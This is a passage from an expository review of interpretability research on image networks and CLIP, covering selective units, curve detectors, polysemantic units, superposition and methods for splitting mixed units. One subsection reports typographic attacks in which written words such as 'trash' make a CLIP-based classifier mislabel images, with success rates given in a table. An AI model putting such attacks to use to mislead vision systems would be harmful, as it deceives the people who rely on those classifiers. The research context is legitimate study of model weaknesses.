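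Rewarding selectivity made the networks less accurate. Even the smallest reward that Leavitt and Morcos tried significantly lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18, and with α = 5 accuracy fell to about 25%. They conclude that class selectivity in single units is neither necessary nor sufficient for a convolutional network to classify images well.

A network could avoid the penalty by spreading the same selectivity over combinations of units, so that no single unit showed it. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the weighted combinations of units that were most selective for classes. The selectivity of these combinations also fell as the penalty increased, so the networks had not simply moved it from single units to combinations. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the best combinations stayed about equally selective whatever the penalty. This makes sense because the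 next layer has to separate the classes and can use combinations to do so.

The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that a network needs units devoted to single classes. It is weaker evidence about units for concepts such as wheels or snow. The penalty does discourage units that respond only to wheels, since vehicles activate them far more than other classes do. But the score uses average activations, so a unit could respond most strongly to wheels and still have similar averages for all classes if it were weakly active on many other things. Leavitt and Morcos didn't measure how many units matched a concept after training with the penalty, so we don't know whether the networks with low selectivity still had units for wheels.

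### Selective units early in training

If networks can do without class-selective units, it is unclear why they develop them. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, looked for the reason by tracking selectivity in a 50-layer ResNet over 90 passes through the ImageNet training images. Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network during the first pass. It then fell over the next few passes in the early and intermediate layers but stayed high in the last group of layers.

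The researchers then removed units at different stages of training, starting with the most selective. In the early and intermediate layers, this generally did more damage during the first few training passes than later, although the effect was unclear in one group of layers. Even during those first passes, removing units in random order did more damage. In the last group of layers, removing the most selective units was, throughout training, more damaging than random removal. This fits with the large losses that Zhou and Bau and their colleagues found, since they mainly studied the last convolutional layer.

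Ranadive and colleagues also penalised selectivity in the early and intermediate layers, using Leavitt and Morcos's penalty term at a much stronger setting, α = −20. Networks penalised from the start of training were significantly less accurate. If the penalty began after the first training pass or later, the network did almost as well as one without it. If the penalty was applied from the start but removed after a few passes, the network recovered slowly, over more than 20 further passes.

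They suggest that a network behaves almost like a single simple layer at the start of training, and that later layers can then use class-selective units in earlier layers as a crude shortcut to the answer. In support, they found that the activations of early and late layers were unusually similar during the first few passes. They present this explanation as speculation. A simpler possibility is that a penalty of this strength, applied to a network that has not learned anything yet, might disrupt training for reasons largely unrelated to selectivity. With α = −1, the timing of the penalty's start made little difference.

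If Ranadive and colleagues are right, many selective units in the early and intermediate layers of a trained network are left over from the beginning of training. A researcher could correctly identify the concept such a unit responds to and still be wrong to use the unit to explain the network's decisions. However, their experiments mainly covered one network architecture and one image dataset.

### Whether separate skills have separate units

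Pictures of a unit's preferred input can encourage the misleading assumption that each unit is responsible for a distinct part of the task, according to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020). People who explain a network through its units often make this assumption. If it were true, deleting the units responsible for one skill would remove that skill and leave the others intact.

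Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tested this because they wanted to turn general networks into narrow ones that specialise in one task. They began with an artificial problem whose component skills are known exactly. The input is a string of 24 zeros and ones. The first six digits are switches, and each switch, when on, selects its own three of the remaining 18 digits. The network has to output whether the number of ones among the selected digits is odd or even. If one switch is on and selects 1, 0 and 1, for example, the answer is "even". With three switches on, the network has to count the ones among nine digits.

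The researchers trained small fully connected networks with two hidden layers on two families of skills. One family used the first three switches, separately and together, and the other used the last three in the same way. They then measured how much each unit mattered for the first combined skill and removed units in stages, starting with the least important. After each stage, they trained the network a little more on that skill to repair incidental damage.

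After Michaud and colleagues had removed as many units as they could while keeping the first skill, they could often still recover part of the second with a small amount of training. The two skills evidently shared units, since otherwise the second would have disappeared long before the first began to suffer. But the amount of sharing depended heavily on the random seed, which determines a network's starting weights. In some networks, the skills were separate enough that removing units could eliminate one and keep the other, although the design and training task were the same.

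Further training could separate the skills. Michaud and colleagues trained the network on the first combined skill while penalising the total size of each unit's weights, which pushes all the weights of an unneeded unit towards zero together. Afterwards they could remove more units without losing the first skill, and they could no longer recover the second at any stage.

These are small networks solving a synthetic problem, and they have no convolutional layers, so we can't tell from the results how often skills share units in image classifiers. The researchers also note that their method of choosing units to remove is simple, and that a better one might separate the skills more cleanly. The experiment does show that networks trained on the same problem can learn to use either separate or shared units, and that chance can decide which. Finding separate units for separate skills in one trained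 network therefore doesn't mean that another network of the same design will have them.

Michaud and colleagues also tried to specialise the language model Llama-3.2-1B in predicting Python code. They removed the units that seemed least important for Python and then trained the model on more Python. After a moderate amount of this training, a model with randomly chosen units removed did about as well. They found no sign of a separate group of Python units, at least none that their estimate of importance could identify. But the extra training may have rebuilt some of what the random removals destroyed, so the result is better evidence of how easily the model recovers than of which units it was using before.

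## Curve detectors, mixed units and multimodal units in InceptionV1 and CLIP

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) argue in *Curve Detectors* that ten units in InceptionV1, an image classifier also called GoogLeNet, detect curves. The group, at OpenAI, spent months studying these units, examining each more closely than is possible with methods that score thousands of units at once.

Researchers chose to study curves partly because people in the field disagreed about which units have a meaning. Most accept that the first layer of an image network contains edge detectors, but many doubt that later units correspond to things like ears or cars. Curves are only a little more complex than edges. They are also easy to draw, and curve detectors are in an early enough layer that researchers can trace their weights back to the pixels.

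### What activates the curve units

The ten units are in an early layer called mixed3b. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an introduction to the group's work, explains that the units respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each unit responds most strongly to a different orientation.

Cammarata and colleagues claim that curves themselves activate the curve detectors, that many kinds of curve activate them, that the units have no meaningful second function, and that together the units cover all orientations. The first claim, which they call "causality", is about what makes a unit respond. Ablation instead tests the effects of that response.

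When the researchers synthesised images to activate the units as strongly as possible, they always got curves, even when they rewarded differences among the images. This is good evidence for the first claim, because synthesis separates the features that activate a unit from those that merely accompany them.

Synthesized images show only the extreme of a unit's range, so ImageNet photographs were also used to study unit 379. It is active in about 11% of cases. Its strongest activations come from curves in its preferred orientation, and weaker ones from curves that are too flat or slightly turned. Its most negative sums, before the network replaces them with zero, come from curves turned more than 45 degrees from that orientation.

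Cammarata and colleagues tested whether unit 379 detects clocks, because many of the photographs that activate it most strongly show them. They split the unit's weighted sum into its terms, each the exact contribution of one activation in the previous layer. They then synthesised images from these contributions, and the images showed the curves in the photographs.

Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly each one activated the unit. The labels "curve", "imperfect curve", "opposing curve" and "unrelated" matched the unit's activations well. Some images activated the unit even though Cammarata had seen no curve in them. The contributions of earlier units showed faint curves in many of these images, and the researchers suggest that unit 379 detects curves that people miss. That is plausible, since Cammarata had begun to see afterimages after looking at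 so many curves. But the earlier units mostly respond to lines and simpler curves, so an image made from their contributions may look curved even if the photograph contains no curve.

The share of curves that the unit detects is harder to establish. Strong activations are so rare that most images labelled as curves seem to activate the unit weakly or not at all. Cammarata and colleagues attribute this at least partly to labelling errors. If a million patches barely activate the unit and someone wrongly labels 1% of them as curves, that adds 10,000 apparent misses. The researchers therefore don't report this share.

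Instead, they calculate how much each kind of image contributes to the unit's total activation. Suppose a unit outputs 10 for 900 patches and 200 for another 50. The weak responses are 18 times as common, but they add 9,000 to the total, while the strong ones add 10,000. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of unit 379's activity. The researchers think labelling errors and noisy images could explain the other 45%, but that is a lot to explain this way. The photographs alone don't show that the unit responds only to curves.

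### Drawn curves and rotated photographs

Cammarata and colleagues used drawings to control the size and angle of curves. Simple drawn curves activated the curve detectors by up to 24 standard deviations more than the average photograph. Colour made little difference, and the detectors responded to curves with a wide range of radii.

The units also responded partially to straight lines at some orientations, so they might have been detecting any outline with the right slant. The researchers tested this by drawing angles made of two straight lines and gradually rounding them into arcs. The units' maximum response increased as the shapes became rounder.

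They also rotated photographs that activate one unit. The unit's activation gradually fell, and the unit for the next orientation became active. The ten units leave two large gaps in the range of orientations and some smaller ones. Other units, which respond to curves in two different orientations, help fill these gaps.

In the tests, barely perceptible changes to a drawing could also shift a curve unit's activation by several standard deviations. The units also respond to short lines perpendicular to the curve. The researchers offer several explanations for this but do not clearly favour one. One possibility is that this response lets curve units also help detect fur in some contexts.

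### Reading the weights and rebuilding the units

The weights are evidence that doesn't depend on a choice of test images. Olah and colleagues examined the 5×5 grids of weights that connect simpler curve units in an earlier layer to the units in mixed3b. When the two units respond most strongly to similar orientations, the positive weights form a curve. At each point along it, the later unit receives positive input if the earlier unit detects a short piece of curve in the right direction. When the two units respond most strongly to opposing orientations, the weights along the curve are negative. For units that respond most strongly to a rotated curve, the pattern of weights is rotated too.

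This account simplifies the network slightly. InceptionV1 computes these connections in two steps, and the researchers multiplied the steps together, ignoring a non-linear function between them. They also say they don't understand the role of many smaller weights.

For *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata and colleagues used the core ideas of the algorithm they had found to build an artificial network by hand. Its curve units responded to drawn curves much as the original units did, across a range of radii and orientations. The proposed algorithm is therefore enough to produce the main behaviour, but the smaller weights in the original network may still matter, because the two sets of units match only approximately.

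Agreement among these tests is much stronger evidence than a long list of top images, because the tests can go wrong in different ways, while the images could all mislead for the same reason. If unit 379 were a clock detector, its top photographs might look the same, but a plain drawn arc wouldn't activate it so strongly. If it responded to any outline with the right slant, it would pass the rotation test, but rounding an angle wouldn't change its response. A unit that also responded to something rare and unrelated might pass both tests, but its weights should include another source of strong positive input.

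Olah and colleagues cite the weights leading out of the curve units as evidence of how the network uses them. Later units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature use the curve units as one would expect. This is good evidence that the network uses them as curve detectors, but it doesn't show how much the final classification depends on them.

The group also found curve units in AlexNet, VGG-19 and a ResNet, and in networks trained on scenes. Olah and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal because they had not yet compared networks systematically. They also found units that detect an identifiable feature with no everyday name. Some respond when one side of a patch has a fine pattern and the other is smooth, which often happens at the edge of an object against a blurred background.

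### A car unit built from windows, wheels and bodies

The same approach works for some later units. Olah and colleagues describe a unit in a layer called mixed4c that responds to cars. It receives positive input from units for windows near the top of its patch and from units for wheels near the bottom. Here is a simplified version with invented weights:

$$K_{\text{window}}=\begin{bmatrix}1&1\\-1&-1\end{bmatrix}\qquad K_{\text{wheel}}=\begin{bmatrix}-1&-1\\1&1\end{bmatrix}$$

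For an upright car, the window unit outputs 1 in both upper positions and the wheel unit outputs 1 in both lower ones. Each grid contributes 2, so the sum is 4. An upside-down car gives −4, and a row of windows with no wheels below gives 2. If the car unit also adds a constant of −3, only the upright car gives a positive result.

The real unit also receives input from units for car bodies and through many other connections. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, ask what justifies picking out three connections and ignoring the rest. Their method starts from a single unit and gives an importance score to each grid of weights that leads to it, directly or through earlier layers. It then removes the least important grids without retraining the network. The score for a grid is

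$$S=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{p,q}\left|a(p,q)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a(p,q)}\right|$$

where a is the H×W map that the grid produces and f is the response of the chosen unit. The fraction after a is the unit's sensitivity, meaning how much f changes when a changes slightly. A position with an activation of 5 and a sensitivity of 0.2 adds 1 to the sum.

Hamblin and colleagues then ran 2,000 ImageNet pictures through the reduced network and compared the unit's activations with its original ones. For one unit in AlexNet's third layer, the two sets of activations remained highly correlated with only 13 of the 12,864 grids kept. Other units quickly lost their original behaviour as grids were removed. In a version of AlexNet trained to need fewer connections, all 896 units in the last three convolutional layers had a correlation above 0.99 with half of their grids kept.

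A diagram with a few connections can therefore describe one unit accurately and another poorly. The correlation is a useful check, but it can be high even if the size of the activations changes, and that change might affect later layers.

### Units with more than one subject

The car unit is unusually clear, but the next layer has no similar unit for cars alone. Olah and colleagues found that the network spreads the car signal over several units that mainly respond to dogs. They call this superposition, and suggest that it saves units and works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

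The best-known polysemantic unit in InceptionV1, number 55 in a layer called mixed4e, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images synthesised to activate it show a complete cat's head with whiskers, and also the shiny metal and corners of a car. These details suggest that the unit isn't just detecting the pair of round, bright shapes that a cat's eyes and headlights have in common, since whiskers and metal wouldn't be needed to activate such a detector.

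Someone who looked only at top images could easily miss a mixture like this. Suppose a collection has 1,000 pictures of cats, with activations spread evenly from 60 to 100, and 1,000 pictures of cars, with activations spread evenly from 50 to 90. The 250 strongest activations all come from cats. A worker who saw the top 60 images would find no exceptions and call this a cat unit, even though the average activation is 70 for cars and 80 for cats.

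Synthesis can miss the mixture too, unless researchers reward differences among the images, as they did in *Feature Visualization*.

Polysemantic units also make the weights harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if a unit that responds to five concepts feeds another that responds to five, a single weight represents 25 possible connections. A positive weight from a unit that responds to cats and cars might help a later unit detect pets or traffic.

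Olah and colleagues say they have spent thousands of hours studying units, and they believe that most units are understandable, or that some combination of units is. This is an informed impression, since they don't give a count. Allowing combinations also makes the claim much weaker than saying that most units have one subject each. Gorton (2024) later found that at least some InceptionV1 units that had seemed uninterpretable help represent interpretable features.

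#### Multifaceted units

A multifaceted unit responds to several distinct kinds of image, whether or not they share a subject. This idea is older than that of a polysemantic unit, which is a multifaceted unit whose subjects are unrelated. In InceptionV1, units for left-facing dog heads and units for right-facing dog heads inhibit each other, and later units respond to both. The later units are multifaceted, but "dog head" is still a good name for them.

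Sadeghi (2018), in *Conceptual Content in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, describes an earlier method by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune that synthesises several images for one unit. The method groups real images into clusters and starts each synthesis from a different cluster, which makes the resulting images more likely to show different facets.

Sadeghi measured how multifaceted the units of VGG-16 are by counting the ImageNet classes among each unit's 100 top images. The top images came from many classes for units in early layers and from fewer classes for most units in later layers.

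This shows that units in later layers are more specific to classes, but it doesn't show how many subjects a unit responds to. A perfect curve detector would count as highly multifaceted because it would respond to many classes, even though it detects only curves. A unit that responded only to one breed of cat and one model of car would look fairly specific, although those subjects are unrelated.

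Pruning can help separate the subjects a unit responds to. Hamblin and colleagues group the images that activate a unit, then find the connections that matter most for each group. They apply this to a unit that responds to both terriers and metal, and obtain a smaller network for each subject. If the two responses depend on different earlier connections, this is better evidence that the unit is mixed than a difference in how the images look. The method still depends on which images the researchers put in each group, and it doesn't give the network separate units for the two subjects.

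### Units for people and ideas in CLIP

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) is a similar study of CLIP, the network that matches pictures with text. It examines versions whose image side is a convolutional ResNet. A 2005 study of the human brain had reported cells that respond to a particular person, such as the actor Halle Berry, whether the subject sees a photograph, a drawing or the written name. Goh and colleagues found units in CLIP that behave similarly.

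One unit in CLIP responds to photographs of people dressed as Spider-Man, comics and drawings of him, an image of the word "spider", and real spiders. By contrast, a person unit in InceptionV1 responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawn faces or text. This difference makes sense because CLIP is trained to match pictures with their captions, which often name the people shown.

Goh and colleagues studied a unit for Donald Trump to find out how selective such units are. They divided its range of activation into equal steps and took a fixed number of images from each, about 650 in all. A person sorted the images without seeing their activations. Over 90% of the images with an activation of more than 30 standard deviations were related to Trump.

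This covers weak responses as well as strong ones, but it doesn't show how many pictures of Trump fail to activate the unit. To test that, the researchers chose pictures by person instead of by activation. They searched online for pictures of various public figures speaking at a microphone and recorded the unit's median activation for each person. Trump had the highest, and people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence, also activated the unit. This is some evidence of coverage, although the test used only clear photographs of faces from a popular search engine.

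Units in CLIP often respond to things related to their main concept. A unit for Barack Obama responds weakly to Michelle Obama, and one for morning responds to pictures of breakfast. Goh and colleagues therefore compare the units to topics. They also warn that the term "concept neurons", which some neuroscientists use, could encourage people to read too much into the units.

A label based on a unit's strongest activations can leave out what the unit usually responds to. Goh and colleagues examined another unit that responds more strongly to "Ghana" than to other written words. Its strongest activations come from flags, country names and similar national associations. Its medium activations, which are much more common, seem to depend mostly on people's ethnicity. Someone who named the unit from its top images might call it a unit for an African country and overlook the medium activations,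 which matter more when checking a network for bias.

### Whether CLIP uses these units

Goh and colleagues tested how units linked to emotions affect CLIP's output by running a blank image through the network and increasing the activation of one such unit. CLIP then gave a higher score to the matching emotion word. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) reports that changing the activation of units in a language model that captions images can remove a concept from the caption.

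Goh and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to sort ImageNet pictures using an average of only three CLIP units per class. The correct class was among its top five guesses for 56.4% of pictures. This is poor for ImageNet, but random guessing would succeed only 0.5% of the time. A few units carry a lot of information about a class, although the classifier's accuracy depends on combining them.

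The researchers also used their findings about the units to try to fool the network. One unit responds to piggy banks and to words such as "price" and "cheap", so they wrote dollar signs over pictures of other things to see whether a classifier based on CLIP would label them piggy banks. They tested each piece of text on 1,000 images, writing it in eight places. The table shows how often the text changed the classifier's answer to the intended class.

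| Text added | Intended class | Success rate | How the researchers found the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | waste container | 95.4% | from a unit's responses |
| "shark" | great white shark | 62.2% | by trying class names |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 46.5% | from a unit's responses |
| Dollar signs | piggy bank | 36.4% | from a unit's responses |

The text covered only about 7% to 8% of the pixels. The researchers found three of these attacks by looking at single units, so the units' responses helped predict an error by the whole network. But text affects many units at once, so the attacks don't show that those particular units caused the errors. The researchers also found effective words without looking at units.

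### How common clear units are in CLIP

Goh and colleagues checked a sample of 50 units from CLIP's last convolutional layer and judged 76% to be interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88%. Another 18% were polysemantic, with recognisable subjects, and they could not make sense of the remaining 6%.

This is one of the better estimates of generality, because the researchers sampled the units instead of choosing good examples. However, the interval reflects only the small sample size, and the people who judged the units were the ones studying them. The figure also depends on what counts as one subject. A unit that responds to both Spider-Man and real spiders counts as mixed unless we treat them as a single theme.

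Some of CLIP's polysemantic units respond to subjects whose names look alike. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another responds to actors and velociraptors. Goh and colleagues suggest that such mixtures may be left over from early in training, when the network could not yet tell the words apart. They don't rule out coincidence, since any two subjects have many features that might happen to overlap.

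Only a few famous people have a unit of their own in CLIP. It represents the great majority of the people it recognises by combinations of units, and the Trump unit, for example, also helps to represent Mike Pence. CLIP represents many emotions in the same way. The combination for "bored" consists mainly of a unit for being relaxed and a unit for being grumpy, and someone who looked at either unit alone would not label it "bored".

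## Single filters or combinations of filters

If many concepts are like "bored" in CLIP, naming a layer's units one at a time will miss them, even if every name is accurate. Single units may therefore not be the right things to name.

### Random directions

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, argued that they are not. Researchers can apply activation maximisation to any list of weights v, one for each unit, by looking for the images x that maximise

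$$\sum_j v_j\,\phi_j(x)$$

where φ is the activation of unit j. To inspect a single unit, they would set its weight to 1 and all the others to 0. Szegedy and colleagues filled the list with random weights instead, so that it described a random direction.

Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most strongly activated single units with those that most strongly activated random directions in a layer's activation space. They used AlexNet and a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, with images the networks had not seen in training. In the digit network, the top images for one unit all had a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction all had a loop at the lower left. In both networks, the top images for random directions seemed to have as much in common as those for units. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the information about meaning lies in the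 layer as a whole and not in its individual units.

The evidence for this is weak. It consists of rows of images with short descriptions and no score, and some of the descriptions are loose, such as "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke". With only ten digits, the most extreme images in any direction will often show the same digit and so look alike. But the result is still a good reason to be careful when judging units by their top images. If a random mixture of units passes the test, passing it is little evidence that a single unit corresponds to a concept.

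### Rotating a layer

A small example shows why a mixture can have coherent top images. Suppose a layer has a lamp unit with activation a and a bed unit with activation b. Each outputs 5 when its object is in the picture and 0 when it isn't. We can describe the layer equally well with two new coordinates:

$$r_1=0.6a+0.8b\qquad r_2=-0.8a+0.6b$$

This is a change of basis, in this case a rotation by about 53 degrees.

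| Picture | a (lamp) | b (bed) | r₁ | r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lamp only | 5 | 0 | 3 | −4 |
| Bed only | 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Both | 5 | 5 | 7 | −1 |

The rotation loses no information, because a and b can be recovered as a = 0.6r₁ − 0.8r₂ and b = 0.8r₁ + 0.6r₂. The top images for r₁ all show a lamp and a bed, so they would look like a coherent set of bedrooms. But r₁ is also fairly high for images with only a lamp or only a bed, so across all the images it matches lamps less well than a does.

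Bau and colleagues tested two hypotheses by rotating a layer's coordinates. If most directions in the layer correspond to concepts, rotation should change which concepts the coordinates match but not how many. If training aligns concepts with units, rotation should reduce the number. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, then ran Network Dissection on the new coordinates as if they were units. The new coordinates matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units.

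They also tried smaller rotations of the real layer, and the number of matched concepts decreased as the rotation got larger. In the two-unit example, a rotation of 5 degrees would give r₁ = 0.996a + 0.087b, which is still almost a pure lamp unit. With 256 units, a full random rotation gives each unit a typical weight of only about 1/16 in a new coordinate, so even a perfect lamp unit would be hard to detect among the other 255.

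In the extended paper, Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on 365 kinds of scene and one on ImageNet. The number of matched concepts fell in both, and fell further in the scene network, which started with more. They also compared the best unit for a concept with the best rotated coordinate. For heads, the coordinate's top images looked highly consistent, but its intersection over union (IoU) across the whole dataset was lower than the unit's. This reconciles the two studies quite well, since Szegedy and colleagues looked only at top images.

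A rotation doesn't have to affect the network's accuracy, because the next layer can reverse it. Zhou and colleagues tested whether later layers could also learn from a rotated layer. They froze the convolutional layers of a scene network and retrained the fully connected layers from scratch. Accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it, so the later layers learned almost as well when concepts weren't aligned with units. The convolutional layers were already trained, though, so we don't know whether the network could have done as well without ever aligning concepts with units.

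This is strong evidence that units are better than random directions, but directions chosen with a concept in mind might do better still.

### Why training might favour single units

If a layer only computed weighted sums, there would be little reason for training to align concepts with units, since the next layer's weights could compensate for any rotation of the layer's outputs. But most networks also apply a non-linear function to each unit separately, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

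Suppose the evidence for a lamp is 0.2, which is just noise, and the evidence for a bed is 3. The layer subtracts 0.5 from each unit before applying ReLU, to remove weak signals. With one unit for each object, the results are 0 for the lamp and 2.5 for the bed. Now suppose instead that one unit holds lamp plus bed (3.2) and the other holds lamp minus bed (−2.8). After the same step, the units hold 2.7 and 0. If the next layer takes half the sum and half the difference to recover the original values, it gets 1.35 for both objects, so the noise is now as strong as the real signal.

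An element-wise function can clean up the signal for a concept more easily when the concept has its own unit. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al.) describes a layer with such a function as having a privileged basis, meaning that its units are special directions for the network and not just for the people inspecting it.

This explains why training could favour single units, but not how often it does. AlexNets trained without human labels also apply an element-wise function, yet they matched far fewer objects than those trained with labels, so the task evidently matters too. Zhou and colleagues suggest, only as an intuition, that batch normalisation reduced the number of matched concepts because it lets a network rotate its units easily during training. But standard batch normalisation rescales each unit separately, so it doesn't mix units by itself.

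### Combinations trained to find a concept

*Net2Vec* compares single filters with combinations whose weights were trained for a particular concept. Fong and Vedaldi used the images and labels from Network Dissection, including 682 concepts that people had outlined. For each concept, they trained one weight per filter, so that the combination would mark the right pixels:

$$M(x)=\sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,[A_k(x)>T_k]\Big)$$

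The square bracket is 1 where the activation A of filter k exceeds its threshold T and 0 elsewhere. The function σ maps the sum to the range from 0 to 1, and the combination marks a pixel if the result is above one half, which happens when the sum is positive. Suppose the weights for "dog" are 2 for a fur filter, 1 for a snout filter and −3 for a grass filter. A pixel where only the fur and snout filters are active gets a sum of 3, so the combination marks it. A pixel where only the fur and grass filters are active gets −1, so the combination doesn't mark it.

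Fong and Vedaldi also used combinations of filters to predict whether a concept appeared anywhere in a picture. For this task, they averaged each filter's activations over the picture before weighting them.

A single filter is a combination with only one non-zero weight, so a well-trained combination should never do worse than any single filter on the images used to train it. The researchers therefore compared the two on separate images. The table gives the percentage of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single filter in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet.

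| Task | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking the concept's pixels | 91.6 | 86.8 | 84.0 | 82.3 | 75.7 |
| Saying whether it is in the picture | 87.8 | 90.2 | 85.0 | 87.9 | 88.1 |

*Net2Vec* reports exceptions for around 10% of concepts, but the figure is 24% for marking pixels in the fifth layer. Most of the exceptions don't seem to be concepts with a filter of their own. In the picture task, 103 of the fifth layer's 133 exceptions had at most 20 training pictures of the concept. With so few examples, training probably fitted the weights to chance features of those pictures.

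Combinations of filters did two to four times as well as single filters in networks trained with human labels, and five to six times as well in networks trained without them. These figures presumably refer to the IoU, because accuracy on a balanced test can't rise fivefold. Single units often have an IoU well below 0.1, so a combination can score several times higher and still outline a concept only roughly.

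Some combinations needed only a few filters. When the task was to mark a concept's pixels, performance peaked at 8 filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. When the task was to detect whether a concept was present, about 15 filters were nearly enough for scenes, and most other categories levelled off by 50. An object therefore typically involves more than one of the fifth layer's 256 filters, but only a small minority of them. Agrawal and colleagues had found something similar for classes such as people and cows.

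Around 15% of the filters in the first layer were each the best single-filter match for at least 20 outlined concepts. Some sharing was unavoidable because there were nearly 11 concepts for every filter in that layer, but many filters in most layers were not the best match for any concept. Matching 20 concepts is good evidence that a filter isn't specific to one of them, but only weak evidence that it represents them all, since it may just be the best match available.

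Fong and Vedaldi also found that in many individual pictures of dogs, the best dog filter never exceeded its threshold, so it scored zero. Among the pictures where each method scored above zero, the combination's outlines were usually informative even in its lowest-scoring tenth, while the single filter's outlines made sense only in its higher-scoring ones. This confirms that the coverage problem Gale and colleagues found also affects the marking of pixels.

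Single-filter labels are still useful. For 82% of the outlined concepts, the IoUs of individual fifth-layer filters correlated significantly with their weights in the combination (with negative weights counted as zero). A filter labelled "dog" is therefore likely to contribute to the dog direction, although the label doesn't identify the other filters that contribute.

Fong and Vedaldi trained the weights with labelled examples, so the results show that the next layer could extract these concepts from combinations of filters, but not that it does. A causal test would have to remove the dog direction from the running network and check whether the network got worse at recognising dogs.

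### More features than units

If a network needs more concepts than a layer has units, the layer can't have a separate unit for each concept. Units that mix concepts would then be a normal result of training. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had already found a clear example in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016). When they synthesized images for one unit in a fully connected layer, they got the same hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub from every starting point.

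Superposition is the leading explanation. Suppose a layer has two units and needs to represent cars, cats and lamps, which it can do by giving them directions 120 degrees apart:

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Cat | 0.5 | −0.87 |
| Lamp | −1 | 0 |

Unit 1 responds equally to cars and cats, so it is polysemantic. To detect a car, the next layer multiplies the two activations by the car's values and adds the products. For a picture of a car, this gives 0.5² + 0.87² = 1. For a picture of a cat or a lamp, it gives −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0. The next layer can therefore recover all three features perfectly from two units, provided that only one feature is present at a time.

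When a picture contains a car and a cat, the activations add up to (1, 0), and the read-outs are 0.5 for the car, 0.5 for the cat and 0 for the lamp. With all three objects, the activations cancel to (0, 0), so the next layer's read-outs are all 0. This interference is a drawback of superposition, and it depends on how often features occur together. If the three objects appear independently, two or more appear together in 0.7% of pictures when each appears in 5% of them, and in 50% when each appears in half.

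Elhage and colleagues observed this trade-off in very small networks, which had to compress invented features into fewer units and then reconstruct them. One experiment used five features of differing importance and two units. When every feature was always active, the network kept the two most important, each in its own direction, and ignored the others. It kept four when each feature was absent 80% of the time, and all five at 90%.

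A feature is therefore most likely to get its own direction if it is important and common. For that direction to lie along a unit, something such as ReLU must also favour units. When Elhage and colleagues applied ReLU to the units that stored the features, common features got their own units, and units became mixed as the features became rarer. This fits the finding by Zhou and colleagues that scene networks mostly have units for objects that help to tell scenes apart. But Elhage and colleagues used small networks with artificial data and a much simpler task. Their results show that superposition can cause mixed units, but not that it caused the unit for cats and cars in InceptionV1.

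Directions may not be the whole answer either. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that networks need non-linear functions to handle interference, and that these functions make the size of an activation matter as well as its direction. For example, a later unit that computes max(0, a − 1.5) outputs 0 when a feature has strength 1 and 0.5 when it has strength 2, so the direction alone isn't enough to predict the output.

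### Splitting a unit by what drives it

If a unit responds to unrelated things, different units in the layer below probably drive each response. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) use this in *PURE* to split a mixed unit into several "virtual" units. They take the 100 images that activate the unit most and calculate how much each unit in the layer below contributes to the activation. To calculate a contribution, they multiply the lower unit's activation by the mixed unit's sensitivity to it, as in Hamblin and colleagues' score for connections.

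Suppose a unit adds 2 times the activation of a fur unit to 3 times the activation of a parallel-lines unit. A picture of a dog, with activations of 4 and 0, gives contributions of (8, 0). A picture of a maze, with activations of 0 and 3, gives (0, 9). The totals are almost the same, but the contributions come from different units. *PURE* sorts the images into groups with similar contributions and treats each group as a virtual unit. It assigns each new image to the group whose average contributions are closest to the image's own.

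One unit in a ResNet responds to hairy dogs and mazes, and another to printed letters and orcas. Dreyer and colleagues tested grouping by contributions on three ResNets trained on ImageNet. They cropped each image to the part that mattered for the unit and used CLIP to compare the crops. In all three networks, grouping by contributions separated the crops better than an earlier method by O'Mahony and colleagues, which groups images by the activations of the whole layer. Those activations also reflect parts of the image that have nothing to do with the unit, which can easily distort the grouping.

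The same measurements roughly indicate how common mixed units are. Dividing the crops into two groups made each group much more uniform for a few hundred of the 2,048 units in ResNet-50's penultimate layer. Dreyer and colleagues take this as a sign that these units are more polysemantic and that most units are fairly monosemantic. But they looked only at the top 100 images, so they could have missed a weaker second subject.

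CLIP also makes imperfect distinctions. One unit seems to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP separated the dogs from the windmills, although the unit was probably responding to the same thing in both. The researchers acknowledge this problem and ask whether the aim should be to separate things that look different to people or things that differ for the network.

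### Sparse autoencoders

*PURE* starts from one unit at a time, so it can't bring together a concept that is spread over several units. A sparse autoencoder can, because it looks for new features in the whole layer. It is a small separate network that turns the layer's activations a into a longer list of features f and then tries to rebuild the activations from them:

$$f=\max(0,\,W_1a+b_1)\qquad \hat a=W_2f+b_2$$

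Training adjusts the weights W and constants b to minimise

$$\|a-\hat a\|^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j$$

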